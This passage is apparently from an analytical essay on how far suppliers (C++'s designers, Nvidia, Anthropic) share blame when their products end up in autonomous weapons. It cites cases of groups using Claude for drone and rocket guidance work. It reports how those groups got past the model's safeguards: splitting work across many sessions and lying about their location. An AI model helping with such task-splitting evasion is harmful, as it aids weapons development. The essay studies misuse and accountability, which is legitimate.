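Its account does not link the project to the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The designs also look different. Drones in a swarm have to exchange information, whereas the drones sent to the petrol station transmitted no radio signals. The developers' demonstration target was in the Donetsk region, not Zaporizhzhia. A connection is still possible, but there is no evidence for one.

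Almost everything known about the project comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, for example, summarises the company's findings and adds no separate evidence about the drones. But those findings are also embarrassing for Anthropic, because its safeguards didn't stop the work at the start and it banned the accounts only after an investigation.

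The case shows that a company hosting a model has only limited advantages over the maker of a compiler. Anthropic could see the work, but eight of the nine accounts it connected with the group had done only ordinary freelance jobs. It could close the accounts, but it couldn't delete code already saved on the developers' computers. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets hid its purpose by splitting the work across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of that group's requests. By the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

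Restrictions also work best on customers who identify themselves. The Pentagon lost access to some uses when it negotiated over a contract, but the Russian developers got several parts of an autonomous weapon by lying about where they were.

### The same model as programming aid and target selector

If the developers had put a version of Claude on the drone instead of the small model and given it the camera's pictures, Claude would have been much the same product, but it would have determined which soldier or lorry the drone hit. Whether a general-purpose model resembles an ordinary tool therefore depends on its role. It can be like a compiler in one role and like the trained drone's detector in another. When it ranks targets for a person to approve, as sources say Claude did in the Iran campaign, the answer depends on how much the approval adds.

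Amodei's argument about reliability is also stronger when Claude selects targets than when it writes code. If Claude writes faulty guidance code, engineers can find many of the faults in a simulator and correct them before a drone flies, but a mistake in selecting a target leads directly to a wrongful strike. A supplier could reasonably allow an army to use its model for programming but not for selecting targets.

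Anthropic isn't in the same position as the designers of C++, even when Claude is only a programming aid. With only a compiler, the Russian developers would have had to work out the swarm's coordination and guidance themselves. Claude contributed to that work, which made it closer to a hired programmer. But a programmer would have known that the target categories included "person" and could have reported it, while it may have been weeks before anyone at Anthropic read the code. How much blame the company deserves depends on what its screening could reasonably have caught and whether it acted quickly once it knew. The developers deserve far more blame because they chose the purpose and hid it.

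### The maker of the onboard computer

The Nvidia Jetson Orin found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage is as general as a programming language. It holds no target profile until somebody installs one, and the same board can run a warehouse robot. The drone probably couldn't have selected a target without a computer of this sort, but it also needed a battery, so being necessary for a strike isn't enough to make a supplier responsible.

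Before investigators showed it photographs, Nvidia could perhaps say that it didn't know where a particular board had gone. It now knows that its boards are reaching Russian attack drones, but it can control only future sales, and those only to a limited extent. In another case in Anthropic's report, a Russian buyer used Claude to plan purchases of European-made goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, with emails that concealed the final customer. The goods weren't Nvidia's, but a manufacturer selling through such a chain sees only a plausible order from a distributor.

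| Supplier | Knowledge of the use | Control over the use | Contribution to selecting targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers of C++ | None of any particular drone | Almost none | A notation |
| Nvidia, for the Jetson | That some boards reach Russian drones | Over future sales, but not boards already sold | The computer that runs the selecting software |
| Anthropic, for Claude as a programming aid | Could detect the work, and eventually did | Refusals and bans, but not over saved code | Code for the weapon, but no selection |
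| A company that knowingly supplies a model to select targets | Knows the purpose from the start | Training, testing and the terms of the contract | The selection itself |

Nvidia's position is closer to that of C++'s designers than to Anthropic's, but it no longer has all the excuses those designers have. It should at least try to trace the boards that investigators recover and stop supplying distributors who pass its boards on. If it did that and some boards still reached Russia, it would be hard to blame Nvidia for the strikes.

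A company that knowingly supplies a model to select targets shares only one of the language designers' excuses, which is that its product has many uses. It may still be right to do so, for instance if the model is well tested and used for stopping missiles. But it owes the army an honest account of where the model fails, and it should refuse uses for which it knows the model is unfit. The army can't take over that duty by promising that every use will be lawful, because the company may know about faults that the army's lawyers can't discover.
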